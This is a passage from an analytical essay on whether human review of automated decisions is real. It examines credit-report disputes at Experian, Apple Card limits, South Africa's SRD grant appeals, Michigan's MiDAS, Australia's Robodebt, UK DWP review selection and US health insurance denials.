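- *Fresh decisions on a random sample.* Experienced staff would decide these cases without seeing the computer's result, so that it could not influence them. Comparing their decisions with the computer's would give an estimate of *e*, and comparing them with the final results would give estimates of *d* and *f*. More than one person should decide each case, because experts disagree.
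- *Cases with known errors.* The organisation could put invented files in the queue, or go back to a past fault as the Allegheny researchers did. Either would measure *d* directly for that kind of error.
- *Details of each change.* These would include whether it helped the decision subject, why the reviewer made it, and whether the person had asked for it.
- *Time spent and records opened.* These would help to separate a reviewer who agreed after checking from one who never checked.

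Setting a target for the override rate would not help. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a reviewer agreeing with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. But an office could meet a target for more overrides by changing results at random, which in the example leaves more errors than the computer made on its own. Green thinks an agency that does not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He would also require agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

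An applicant could not work out her chance on appeal from even a good estimate of *d* based on routine review, because she may send evidence that the routine reviewer never saw.

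## Credit: disputes that consumers expect a person to investigate

People who dispute an error in an American credit report often send new evidence, such as a bank statement, a cancelled cheque or a letter settling a debt. The reports come from *credit bureaus*, companies that collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the three largest. The bureaus get the records from *furnishers*, which include banks, card companies and debt collectors.

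*Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) cites a Federal Trade Commission study that found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers. One in twenty had errors serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for one.

### From a letter to a three-digit code

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a bureau to "conduct a reasonable reinvestigation" when a consumer disputes an item, normally within 30 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that it had failed to do this. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes each step of a dispute. Experian contests the case, so the complaint's claims about its conduct remain allegations.

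Suppose a woman owed a card company $2,000, settled the debt for $1,200, and still finds $800 outstanding on her report. To dispute this on Experian's website, she has to choose a reason from a list that has no entry for a settled debt. The instructions are to choose "Account paid in full" instead. Experian converts this into code 106, which means only that she disputes the account's status or history. If she had phoned or written, an agent could have used code 010, "Settlement or partial payments accepted".

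If she encloses the settlement letter, under Experian's policy an agent decides whether it proves her case. An agent who finds it conclusive can correct the record without asking the card company. Experian calls this an internal update and resolves a minority of disputes this way. Otherwise, Experian fills in a one-page electronic form with her personal details, the account as it currently appears, the code and sometimes a short description. Agents should also attach relevant documents, but the CFPB alleges that they sometimes don't.

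The card company replies with a two-digit code meaning either that the record is accurate or that Experian should change or delete it. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute. Experian then sends the woman a letter with the result. If the card company never recorded the settlement, its employee could look up the account, see $800 outstanding and confirm the incorrect balance. The employee's review would then amount to an automated re-check, even though staff at both companies had handled her dispute.

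The law sets duties for the bureau at each stage, and the CFPB alleges failures at each:

| Stage | What the bureau must do | What the CFPB alleges about Experian |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the dispute | Notify the furnisher within five business days, with all relevant information | Wrong or vague codes, missing documents and more than 2 million late notices |
| Weighing the reply | Correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify | Accepting replies that contradicted the consumer's documents or made no sense |
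| Reporting the result | Send written results within five business days of finishing | Letters that leave the consumer to work out what changed |
| Afterwards | Take reasonable steps to keep deleted errors out, and tell the consumer within five business days if one returns | Checks that stop only the original furnisher from reporting a deleted account again |

In a consent order with Equifax, the CFPB (2025) specified that the results of a dispute investigation must include whether the bureau found the item inaccurate or incomplete and what it did in response. According to the CFPB, some of Experian's letters stated only that an item "was either updated or deleted", while others reported an update but showed identical "before" and "after" pictures of the account.

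Most people probably take "investigation" to mean that somebody reads the settlement letter and, if it contradicts the card company's reply, asks the company why. The CFPB wants something close to this. It faults Experian for not questioning furnishers about contradictions or checking cheap, reliable sources such as bankruptcy court records. But neither the CFPB's complaint nor Wu and colleagues' report includes a survey of what consumers expect. People who send documents presumably hope that somebody will read them, though a careful person might enclose a settlement letter even if she doubted that anyone would read it.

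### Clerks with and without discretion

Wu and colleagues work for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that first reported on the dispute process in 2009. According to their summary of that report, the bureaus' dispute staff, some employed by contractors abroad, did little more than choose codes, and the same four or five codes covered over 80% of disputes. Staff did not examine documents, contact consumers or use any discretion. As late as 2012, the bureaus maintained that their systems could not forward consumers' documents to furnishers. Consumers who expected a person to investigate their disputes in those years were wrong, although a person did handle them.

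The bureaus have since given their staff more authority, at least on paper. Around 2013 they began sharing consumers' documents with furnishers electronically. Under a 2015 settlement with the attorneys general of 31 states, a bureau that does not otherwise make the change a consumer wants must assign an agent to review her documents, and the agent must have the discretion to make the change. So under the rules, a consumer is right to believe that a person at the bureau can correct her report.

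It is unclear how often agents use this discretion. The CFPB gives no figure for Experian's "minority" of internal updates. In 2017 it reported that at least one of the bureaus had not considered consumers' documents and had relied entirely on the furnisher. Wu and colleagues concluded two years later that bureaus were still accepting furnishers' answers without checking them. However, they drew their cases from lawsuits and complaints, so we can't infer from those cases what share of disputes went wrong.

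In one case they describe, a dispute failed even though a person answered it. Chrysler's finance company sued Gary Sullivan over a debt and lost, but kept reporting the debt. Sullivan disputed it 21 times, and neither the finance company nor the bureaus changed the record. The employee who processed his dispute testified that she looked at the status of the account, the contract and the application. She did not read the account notes because she had been trained not to. The form came with a document attached, but she did not know whether there was a way to look it up.

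### The case against Experian

The CFPB gives examples of furnishers' replies that could not be right. In some, the overdue amount was larger than the whole debt. In others, a borrower first fell behind on a loan a month after paying it off. The CFPB alleges that Experian sometimes altered such replies according to preset rules to make them look consistent, without asking the furnisher which figure was wrong. Rohit Chopra, then the agency's director, accused Experian of "sham investigations" in the announcement of the suit.

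Even after a successful dispute, the correction may not last. If a lender deletes a disputed debt and then sells it to a debt buyer, the buyer can report it again under its own name. The CFPB says Experian could have caught many of these cases by comparing details such as the original creditor and the date of the first missed payment. Consumers who thought they had corrected their reports found that the same error had returned without explanation.

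The complaint alleges that Experian failed to forward more than 2 million disputes to furnishers within five business days between January 2018 and October 2021, the largest number it cites. Experian typically processes over a million disputes a month, according to the CFPB, so if its volume was similar then, roughly 4% were late. A delay can make someone lose a mortgage, but a fully automated process can also run late, so this allegation is little evidence of what Experian's staff could change.

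A smaller allegation is more relevant. In the second half of 2020, furnishers agreed with consumers that some accounts wrongly listed somebody as a joint user, but Experian's software rejected some of the furnishers' corrections. Experian's agents then allegedly reviewed these disputes manually and did not remove the joint users either, so the errors stayed in more than 1,700 files.

According to Law360, Experian asked the court in April 2025 to dismiss the suit, calling it an untimely "attempt to legislate through enforcement". It also argued that the CFPB had not identified actual inaccuracies. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Because the CFPB enforces the law for the public, it does not have to show an inaccuracy, unlike a consumer who sues on her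 own behalf.

The judge twice dismissed the claims about 2018 to 2021 as too late, because of problems with an agreement that extended the CFPB's deadline, but let the agency amend them. The same court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Partial Motion to Dismiss and Motion to Strike* (2025) allowed the claims to proceed. By then the CFPB had filed a second amended complaint, which still alleges inadequate reinvestigations, unclear results and returning errors.

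Martinez, writing for Reuters in August 2025, described the suit as one of the few that the Trump administration had not abandoned. Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the judge struck out one of Experian's six defences, which relied on a doctrine against unreasonable delay, and refused to strike out four others. In July 2026 the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, still described the exchange of evidence as ongoing, and no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

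### Disputing again

The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts about 3.9 million complaints about the three bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025. Since 2020, about 90% of complainants have said that they already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Experian has confirmed this at about the same rate since 2024, but Equifax confirmed it for only about 37% and TransUnion for about 30%. The figures are hard to interpret, partly because credit-repair companies and other third parties also file complaints, sometimes without disclosing their involvement.

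People who dispute repeatedly may no longer believe that anyone will investigate carefully. Some may know of no other route. Others may be preparing to sue, and Wu and colleagues mention consumers who went to court after several fruitless disputes. One person who complained to the CFPB wrote that the bureaus "never look further into the issues", so at least some people keep complaining after losing faith in the process.

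A complaint to the CFPB works a little like an appeal, since the agency sends it to the credit bureau for a reply. The bureaus reported relief, usually a change to the credit report, in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 but less than 2% in 2021 (CFPB, 2023). The agency blamed the bureaus for the drop because they had refused to review most complaints, based on unsubstantiated suspicions that third parties were involved. A consumer who judged her chances in 2021 by the results from 2019 would have greatly overestimated them.

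Neither the CFPB nor Wu and colleagues count people who gave up after one dispute, so we do not know whether a letter reporting a finished investigation persuades people with a real error to stop. The CFPB found that the bureaus answered many complaints with nearly identical text, which they had used more than 1,000 times. A standard reply can follow a proper check, but the consumer cannot tell from the reply whether there was one.

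### What bank staff can change

Correcting a credit report removes one obstacle, but the lender still has to decide whether to make the loan. At the German banks in Züger and colleagues' study, which covered consumer loans of up to about a million euros, the credit agency's score strongly influences the bank's own recommendation. Before that recommendation is made, front-desk advisers can affect the result by helping applicants fit their finances into the form. Mistakes in the form are a common reason applications fail.

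Staff can also override the recommendation afterwards, but management sets the rules that produce it, and an adviser cannot change those rules for a customer. An override does not correct the credit agency's records, so if a bank lends to someone despite an error on her file, the same error may affect her application at the next bank.

Online applicants have less access to this help. One banker complained that online forms have no free-text field, so the bank never learns about circumstances that the form does not cover. Züger and colleagues point out that these applicants have to do part of the adviser's job. Two people could apply to the same bank expecting somebody to consider an unusual income, and only the one who visited a branch might be right. Experian's website similarly offers consumers fewer ways to describe a dispute than agents use for letters and calls.

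Advisers may not be able to describe the system accurately to customers either. Staff who worked with it every day called it AI, but managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules and did not use machine learning.

### Apple Card's six-month wait

Apple Card customers complained that they could not get any explanation. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman made the lending decisions. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that November that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He also wrote that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference.

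That was the customer's complaint, not a finding by the department. The department asked Goldman about the people who had sent it complaints, and the bank could identify the reasons in every case, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. Customers were not getting these explanations. Lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency.

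Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit limits. After the entrepreneur and an Apple co-founder complained in public, Goldman reviewed their wives' files and, within days, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the waiting period. The department took this as evidence that the bank could have allowed earlier reviews of credit terms.

The two increases show that Goldman could change an automated result, but they are a poor guide to anyone else's chances because the bank was under intense public pressure and the department does not report how many ordinary appeals succeeded. The increases also do not prove that the first limits were mistakes.

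Giving staff more discretion would not necessarily have helped women. Before the 1970s, credit managers used their own judgement and typically required a woman to have a male co-signer. More recently, the department has found that other lenders gave staff too much discretion over applications, which it lists as an improper practice.

In October 2024 the CFPB fined Goldman $45 million and Apple $25 million over customer service failures at Apple Card, according to Michigan Public (2024). The CFPB also ordered Goldman to pay customers $20 million.

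### Losses from the error and losses from the belief

The truthful-description test gives different results for these cases. Apple Card customers who heard that they had to wait six months were not mistaken about the rule. Telling them accurately who could change their limits would not have shortened the wait. If they lost anything, it was because the bank offered no earlier appeal. A better explanation of the limit itself might have helped them improve their credit record, but that is separate from knowing who could change the limit.

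The woman who settled her card debt, by contrast, had alternatives. If Experian had told her at the start that it would probably send the card company a general code and accept the answer, the $800 error would still have been on her report. If a lender had refused her the next day, the error would have caused the loss. But she could have phoned Experian so that an agent could choose the more precise code, or sent the settlement letter straight to the card company, since federal rules require furnishers to investigate disputes they receive directly. If either step would have corrected the record before she applied for a mortgage, her belief in the investigation caused part of the loss.

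She would do best to send the letter to both the bureau and the company that supplied the information, and to keep copies. The bureau's duty to reinvestigate begins only when she disputes the item with it, so without that dispute she could not later sue it for failing to reinvestigate. Consumers also cannot sue to enforce the rule on direct disputes with the company.

The law firm Consumer Attorneys has published a complaint that may describe a loss of this kind. A woman alleges that Experian mixed wrong information into her file and told her on three dates between October and December 2023 that her dispute was still open. She disputed the information again in April 2025, 16 months after the last message. If she waited because she thought somebody was working on it, some of the harm during those months came from that belief. Nobody has tested her allegations in court, and the dates alone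 aren't enough to establish why she waited.

The CFPB also alleges that consumers waste time gathering documents that Experian then ignores. This comes close to being a distinct harm caused by false belief, because some consumers presumably wouldn't have gathered the documents if they had known. Others would have sent them anyway, hoping for an agent who used discretion.

A deleted error that returns to a credit report can mislead a consumer, whether a person or a computer deleted it. A consumer who receives a letter confirming the deletion has good reason to stop checking her report. If a debt buyer then reports the debt again, she may find out only when a lender refuses her. A warning that this could happen would let her check before applying for credit.

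Lawsuits are unlikely to reveal how much consumers lose through false beliefs about investigations. A consumer who spends weeks on a sham investigation of a record that turns out to be accurate has no claim under the reinvestigation rules, because she cannot show an inaccuracy. The CFPB does not have to show one. But it accuses Experian of unfair practices, and its summary of the claims includes none for deceiving consumers about who would investigate, so it could win without proving what any consumer believed.

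## Public benefits: appeals that repeat the automated check

American borrowers have to guess whether anyone will read the documents they send to a credit bureau. South Africans refused a Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant have a more definite promise, because the law lets them appeal to a body called the Independent Tribunal.

The grant pays R370 a month, roughly $20, to adults under 60 who cannot support themselves. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a group that organises working-class communities, challenged the grant's rules. The High Court found many of those rules unconstitutional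 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The government has appealed, so the findings may not stand.

### One deposit, from application to appeal

Suppose that an unemployed man receives R800 from his sister towards a family funeral and has no other money that month. Under the rules that Twala examined, his application would go like this:

1. He applies online, which is the only way to apply. The form asks how much money he received in the past month, including gifts. He cannot upload anything that the form does not request.
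2. SASSA looks for him in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. SASSA checks with his bank whether more than R624 came into his account that month. The check counts every deposit as income, whatever its purpose.
4. If the bank check and the databases disagree, SASSA treats the bank check as definitive.
5. SASSA refuses the grant. He has 90 days to appeal online, but he may not submit any evidence or information that he did not give with his application.

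He can't show what the money was for, because the application form has no place for the funeral bill and the appeal excludes anything that was not in the application. The state's lawyers conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow and accepted that it should become a complete rehearing at which people could present further evidence.

Twala ruled that "income" means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments, so the R800 should not have counted. He described the bank check as "fully automated" and noted that SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports. His order would remove the word "not" from the rule on appeals, so that people could send new evidence.

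It is less clear how far the appeal itself was automated. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the lawyer for the Department of Social Development told a hearing in August 2026 that the tribunal verifies the information from the databases to determine whether the applicant qualified. That could describe a person reading each file or a computer running the comparison again. The difference hardly matters for the man with the funeral money, because even a conscientious tribunal member would see an R800 deposit and a form, but no bill to set against them. She would have the authority to help him but would lack the information, so her review would be nominal.

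### A tribunal with a million appeals a month

Applicants had good reason to expect that people would decide their appeals. In May 2022, SASSA told a committee of the Western Cape Provincial Parliament (2022) that it gave reasons when it declined an application and that the applicant could then appeal to the Independent Appeals Tribunal. The *Social Assistance Act, 2004* requires the minister to appoint "appropriately qualified persons" to the tribunal. In December 2025, two committees of the Parliament of South Africa (2025) considered the qualifications and backgrounds of the minister's candidates.

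So many people appealed that individual attention to each case seems unlikely. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) reports that in each month from July to October 2022, people lodged between 1.2 and 1.5 million appeals against refusals based on their means. The tribunal had received 2,591 appeals about various grants as of 30 September 2022, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, but that figure evidently leaves out most SRD appeals. Spending five minutes on each of a million appeals a month would require about 520 people working full time.

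All of those means-based appeals failed. Across all types of SRD appeal, between 0.5% and 0.83% succeeded. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit. The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, gave a similar figure at the August 2026 hearing, saying that people lodged a million appeals a month and that 99% failed. He called this "a massive red flag". SASSA repeats the bank check monthly and can refuse the same person several times, so a million appeals a month does not mean 12 million different people a year.

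Accurate refusals are unlikely to explain such a low overturn rate, because both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. In a 2021 report cited by the applicants, university researchers and a Treasury team estimated that out-of-date records might cause about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, to be wrongly rejected. They based this on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, and the estimate predates the 2022 rules. Even if only one in ten of the refusals under appeal was wrong, an overturn rate of 0.83% could correct at most about 8% of the errors.

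People kept appealing anyway. Some may have expected a tribunal member who would understand about the funeral. Others may have reasoned that an appeal cost almost nothing. If an appeal uses R2 of mobile data and brings in R370 when it succeeds, it is worth making at any chance of success above about 0.5%, which is close to the actual overturn rate in 2022. Hungry people may also try every option they have. The applicants submitted 79 affidavits from people affected by the rules. The synopsis and the judgment use these as evidence of wrongful refusals and missing payments, but neither reports who those people thought would hear their appeals.

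### Why fewer people got the grant

Approvals almost halved in April 2022, when the government moved the grant under new regulations. The judgment gives the number of applications and approvals, from which the share approved follows:

| Month | Income limit | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | R595, applied only on appeal | Over 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
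| April 2022 | R350 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | R624 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

Neither side disputed that the new regulations caused this fall by cutting the income limit and making the bank check definitive. A false belief about who hears appeals at the tribunal cannot explain it, because that belief could change what someone does after a refusal, but these figures are for SASSA's approvals. If anything, expecting a sympathetic hearing would have made people more likely to apply.

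The share of applications approved did not change between March and April, so the immediate fall in approvals reflected a fall in applications. Some people may have seen that they no longer qualified. Others may not have reapplied yet, because the new rules allowed payment only on applications made from April 2022 onwards. A year later the share approved was lower, even though the government had raised the income limit to R624 after another lawsuit, so the limit alone does not explain who got the grant.

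The government estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the threshold, but it budgeted for far fewer. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, told Daily Maverick in *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) that the barriers to applicants came after the Treasury had fixed the amount available. Twala agreed that the online process and the checks had the ulterior purpose of reducing uptake to keep spending within the budget.

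The Treasury denied this. It argued that any benefit on this scale needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, and that no other method could show people's means as reliably as the bank check. It said the appeal was the remedy for mistaken refusals and did not oppose widening it. It estimated that ignoring loans and gifts would cost up to R60 billion more a year, when the government was already spending R321.6 billion more than it raised. The state also said that anyone could apply quickly with a smartphone, borrowed from a friend or a local chief if necessary. Twala rejected this last point because many of the poorest applicants live in remote areas with poor networks or cannot use the technology.

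Cost is a serious argument for a low grant or a low income limit, but a much weaker one for counting funeral money as income and then refusing to look at the funeral bill. The state more or less accepted this when it conceded that the appeal was too narrow, although Twala worried that even a wider appeal would come too late for people who needed food.

In March 2025, Twala gave the state permission to appeal against the whole judgment because the case was complex and of public importance. Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends a court's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The department's lawyer argued that no workforce could replace a system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court ordered a redesign. He said applicants could now use kiosks at SASSA offices, but Brickhill replied that these were pilots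 at only some offices. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, the judges also questioned whether the kiosks were enough. The court had not ruled by 25 November.

### What the truth could have done for a refused applicant

If SASSA had told the man with the funeral money that appeals like his never succeeded, he would not have appealed, but he would still have had no grant. His loss came from the definition of income and from an appeal process that could not help him.

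An applicant wrongly listed in the unemployment insurance database might have done better knowing that the appeal only repeats the automated check. The department's lawyer told the appeal court that SASSA gives refused applicants the reason, and that they can then correct their details on the database concerned. If that works, an applicant who waits for the tribunal instead of writing to the insurance fund loses R370 for every month of delay, and her misunderstanding of what the tribunal does would have caused part of that loss. Twala thought it absurd to make applicants responsible for the government's records. Correcting a record may also be very hard for someone without a phone or bus fare, but it is still the step most likely to change the result of the next automated check.

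Knowing that the bank check counted any deposit could also have helped, because relatives could then have arranged to pay the undertaker directly. But this also shows how perverse the rule was. Brickhill argued that it rewarded people for starving, and someone who understood it and turned down her neighbours' help to stay under R624 would have gone hungrier as a result.

### A hearing before the money stops

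In 1970, the US Supreme Court set out what a hearing must include to protect people on welfare. *Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned New York City residents whose payments the city had stopped or planned to stop. Before the city stopped payments, a caseworker discussed her doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor reviewed the case, and the recipient could send a written statement to a more senior official. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped.

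The court held that this order of events violated constitutional due process. Because a welfare recipient may have nothing else to live on, the state has to hold the hearing before it ends the payments. It must tell her the reasons in time for her to prepare. She must be able to speak in person, present evidence, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she can get one. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the original decision, and must rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing and give reasons for the decision.

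Two of the court's points apply closely to apparent human involvement. It thought written statements were unrealistic for many recipients, because they might lack the education to write effectively and could not adjust their arguments to what the decision-maker seemed to find important. It also did not accept having the caseworker present the recipient's side, since she had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. Recipients therefore needed access to the person who decided, even if their caseworker was sympathetic.

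The South African appeal would fail the *Goldberg* test on evidence alone, but *Goldberg* does not apply in South Africa or to every American benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed the importance of the payment, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. The Treasury's arguments about fraud and scale would count on the government's side.

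### Michigan's fraud findings

A right to a hearing is of little use to people who miss the notice. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with information from employers and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked for a few weeks and then became unemployed could appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

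The federal appeals court that considered the claimants' allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) described the next steps. The system sent people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal. The agency could demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Callers to the agency's help line often could not get through.

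Claimants who appealed in time had a working remedy, because an administrative law judge could overturn the finding. Many missed the chance because they did not know they had been accused. This was a failure of notice, and an honest statement of who made the finding would not have helped claimants who never opened the notice.

Michigan also provides an unusually direct comparison of fraud findings made with and without staff. The agency reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and concluded that about 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. But a claimant who knew that an employee had handled her file could not safely assume that the accusation was sound.

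The agency refunded millions of dollars, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages. The review counted wrong findings but did not establish how many people paid because they trusted the agency, how many found an appeal too daunting, or how many first learned of the finding against them when their tax refund was taken.

### Robodebt and the missing phone number

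Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2016, its welfare department ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It divided people's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when they claimed benefits. A student who earned all her money in the summer could appear to have hidden income during term. Before the scheme, compliance officers could ask employers for payslips to settle a discrepancy. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, or the department would use the average.

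The department wanted people to respond online, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that its first letters left out the compliance helpline's telephone number. The early scheme therefore offered less apparent human involvement than the old one, and some people had trouble reaching a person when they wanted to. If they did reach one, payslips could change the calculation, because staff could replace the average with the real figures. A plea without payslips was much less likely to help, because averaging was the department's default.

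Independent reviewers could do more. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an income average did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge such rulings in the tribunal's higher division, whose decisions are public, and kept using averages for everyone else. People deciding whether to appeal had no easy way to learn of these successes, which might have persuaded them that appealing was worthwhile.

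In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. That figure doesn't show how many people gave up disputing their debts, because the department could take money from current benefits and tax refunds without anyone's agreement. Some people did pay debts they disputed. A Senate inquiry in 2017 and the Royal Commission that reported in 2023 heard about people's fear, their exhausting attempts to get answers and their missing records. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal.

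Robodebt is the stronger case for harm from a false belief, since people who paid could have had the debt cancelled on appeal. But the most important false belief was that the debt was lawful, which people could hold whether they thought an officer had calculated it or knew that a computer had sent the bill. A letter explaining that the department had guessed their fortnightly income from an annual total, and that tribunal members had rejected this method, would have given them an excellent reason to appeal. It would have been much more useful than a letter saying only that no human had checked the debt.

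### "A DWP member of staff"

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to examine in its Targeted Case Reviews. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that decisions in these reviews "will always be made by a DWP member of staff".

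The promise concerns the result of the review, but the department uses the model earlier, when it chooses whom to review. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reported findings from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, that claimants have 14 days to send evidence, which may involve finding documents from years ago, and risk losing the benefit if they fail. The department can keep its promise even if no official has looked at a claim before the letter goes out, though a claimant might assume from the letter that an official had noticed something odd.

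In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-welfare staff used their own judgement about whom to investigate and disregarded many of the computer's scores. It is unclear whether British staff will do the same. The DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that the model is meant to help officials prioritise cases. Under that description, officials could drop a claim that the model has picked, or they could work through the list from the top.

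Accurate decisions by staff cannot undo an unfair selection of people to review. For example, two groups might each have 10,000 claimants, with errors in 5% of each group's claims. A model picks 500 people from the first group and 1,000 from the second, in effect at random within each. Staff then decide every case correctly, finding 25 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, and clearing 475 and 950 people respectively. Nobody wrongly loses money, but people in the second group go through twice as many needless reviews. The department's records would also show twice as many errors in that group, and a later model trained on them could pick even more of its members.

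Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that in February 2024 the DWP's internal analysis of a different model found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a human always made the decision. That safeguard protects people from a wrong decision but does little for those whom the model refers more often than it should. The disparities alone do not prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in how often their claims contain errors. The department had redacted much of the detail needed to check this.

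The Administrative Fairness Lab's research reported that 21% of reviews find a payment error. It also counted more than a million reviews a year, so if that share holds throughout, around 790,000 find nothing wrong. The 21% figure covers the whole review programme, so it is weak evidence about the new model. It slightly supports the department's promise, since staff who only confirmed the computer's suspicions would presumably find errors much more often. The human decision may well be real, but people whose payments are left unchanged can still have spent two anxious weeks looking for old bank statements.

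The department has good reasons to want a better way to choose which claims to review. It says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion and that analytics can reduce incorrect payments. Overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. A model that picked out errors more accurately would also spare some claimants a pointless review. The department keeps some of the criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, presumably because claimants who knew them could avoid detection. Healey said the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

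Officials who carefully follow a mistaken rule can also repeat its error, just as a computer can. The same committee reports that the DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance, and pursued some of them for debts, because its guidance was flawed. The department expects to review 200,000 cases to find everyone affected.

The DWP has also begun to use bank data, and in October 2026 it issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that may break the rules on savings or time abroad. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and may lead to further enquiries. If staff follow this, a claimant holding money for a relative's funeral could explain the deposit before staff changed her benefit, whereas SASSA's bank check would have decided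 against her.

The department could show how much its staff contribute to selection by publishing the share of claims selected by the model that staff drop before writing to the claimant. If the model selects someone's unusual but correct claim, she can avoid the review altogether only if staff drop the claim at this stage.

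## Health insurance: denials said to be reviewed by doctors

A spokesperson has promised British benefit claimants that a member of staff will always decide. UnitedHealth and Cigna, two large American health insurers, similarly promised customers in writing that clinicians would decide what care their insurance covered. Some customers have sued, alleging that software decided instead. By September 2026, no court had ruled on whether doctors really reviewed their claims.

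### From a doctor's order to an appeal

American insurers usually pay only for treatment that they consider *medically necessary*. They may check this before the treatment, which they call *prior authorisation*, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. A refusal typically happens like this:

1. The doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the patient's condition and treatment, sometimes with medical notes.
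2. Software compares the codes with the insurer's coverage rules and suggests an answer.
3. An employee accepts or rejects the suggestion.
4. The insurer sends a letter with its reasons and instructions for appealing. The patient can appeal, or the doctor's office can do it for her.

The third step can involve very little scrutiny. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that a large insurer's software may produce thousands of suggestions a day. In this account, reviewers concentrate on the complex ones, check the rest for irregularities and approve them as a batch, and the computer records the reviewer's name and the time. CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to the industry, produced the article, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

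The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. The plaintiffs wanted *post-acute care*, such as a stay in a nursing facility after a serious illness. Insurers assess this care before or while the patient receives it, so a refusal can end coverage partway through a stay. The patient must then pay for the rest or go without.

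A patient who is refused coverage can appeal in four stages, according to *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025). An independent review organisation looks at the refusal first, and the patient can ask the same organisation to reconsider. The patient can then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Patients normally have to complete all four stages before they can sue.

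### UnitedHealth's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians"

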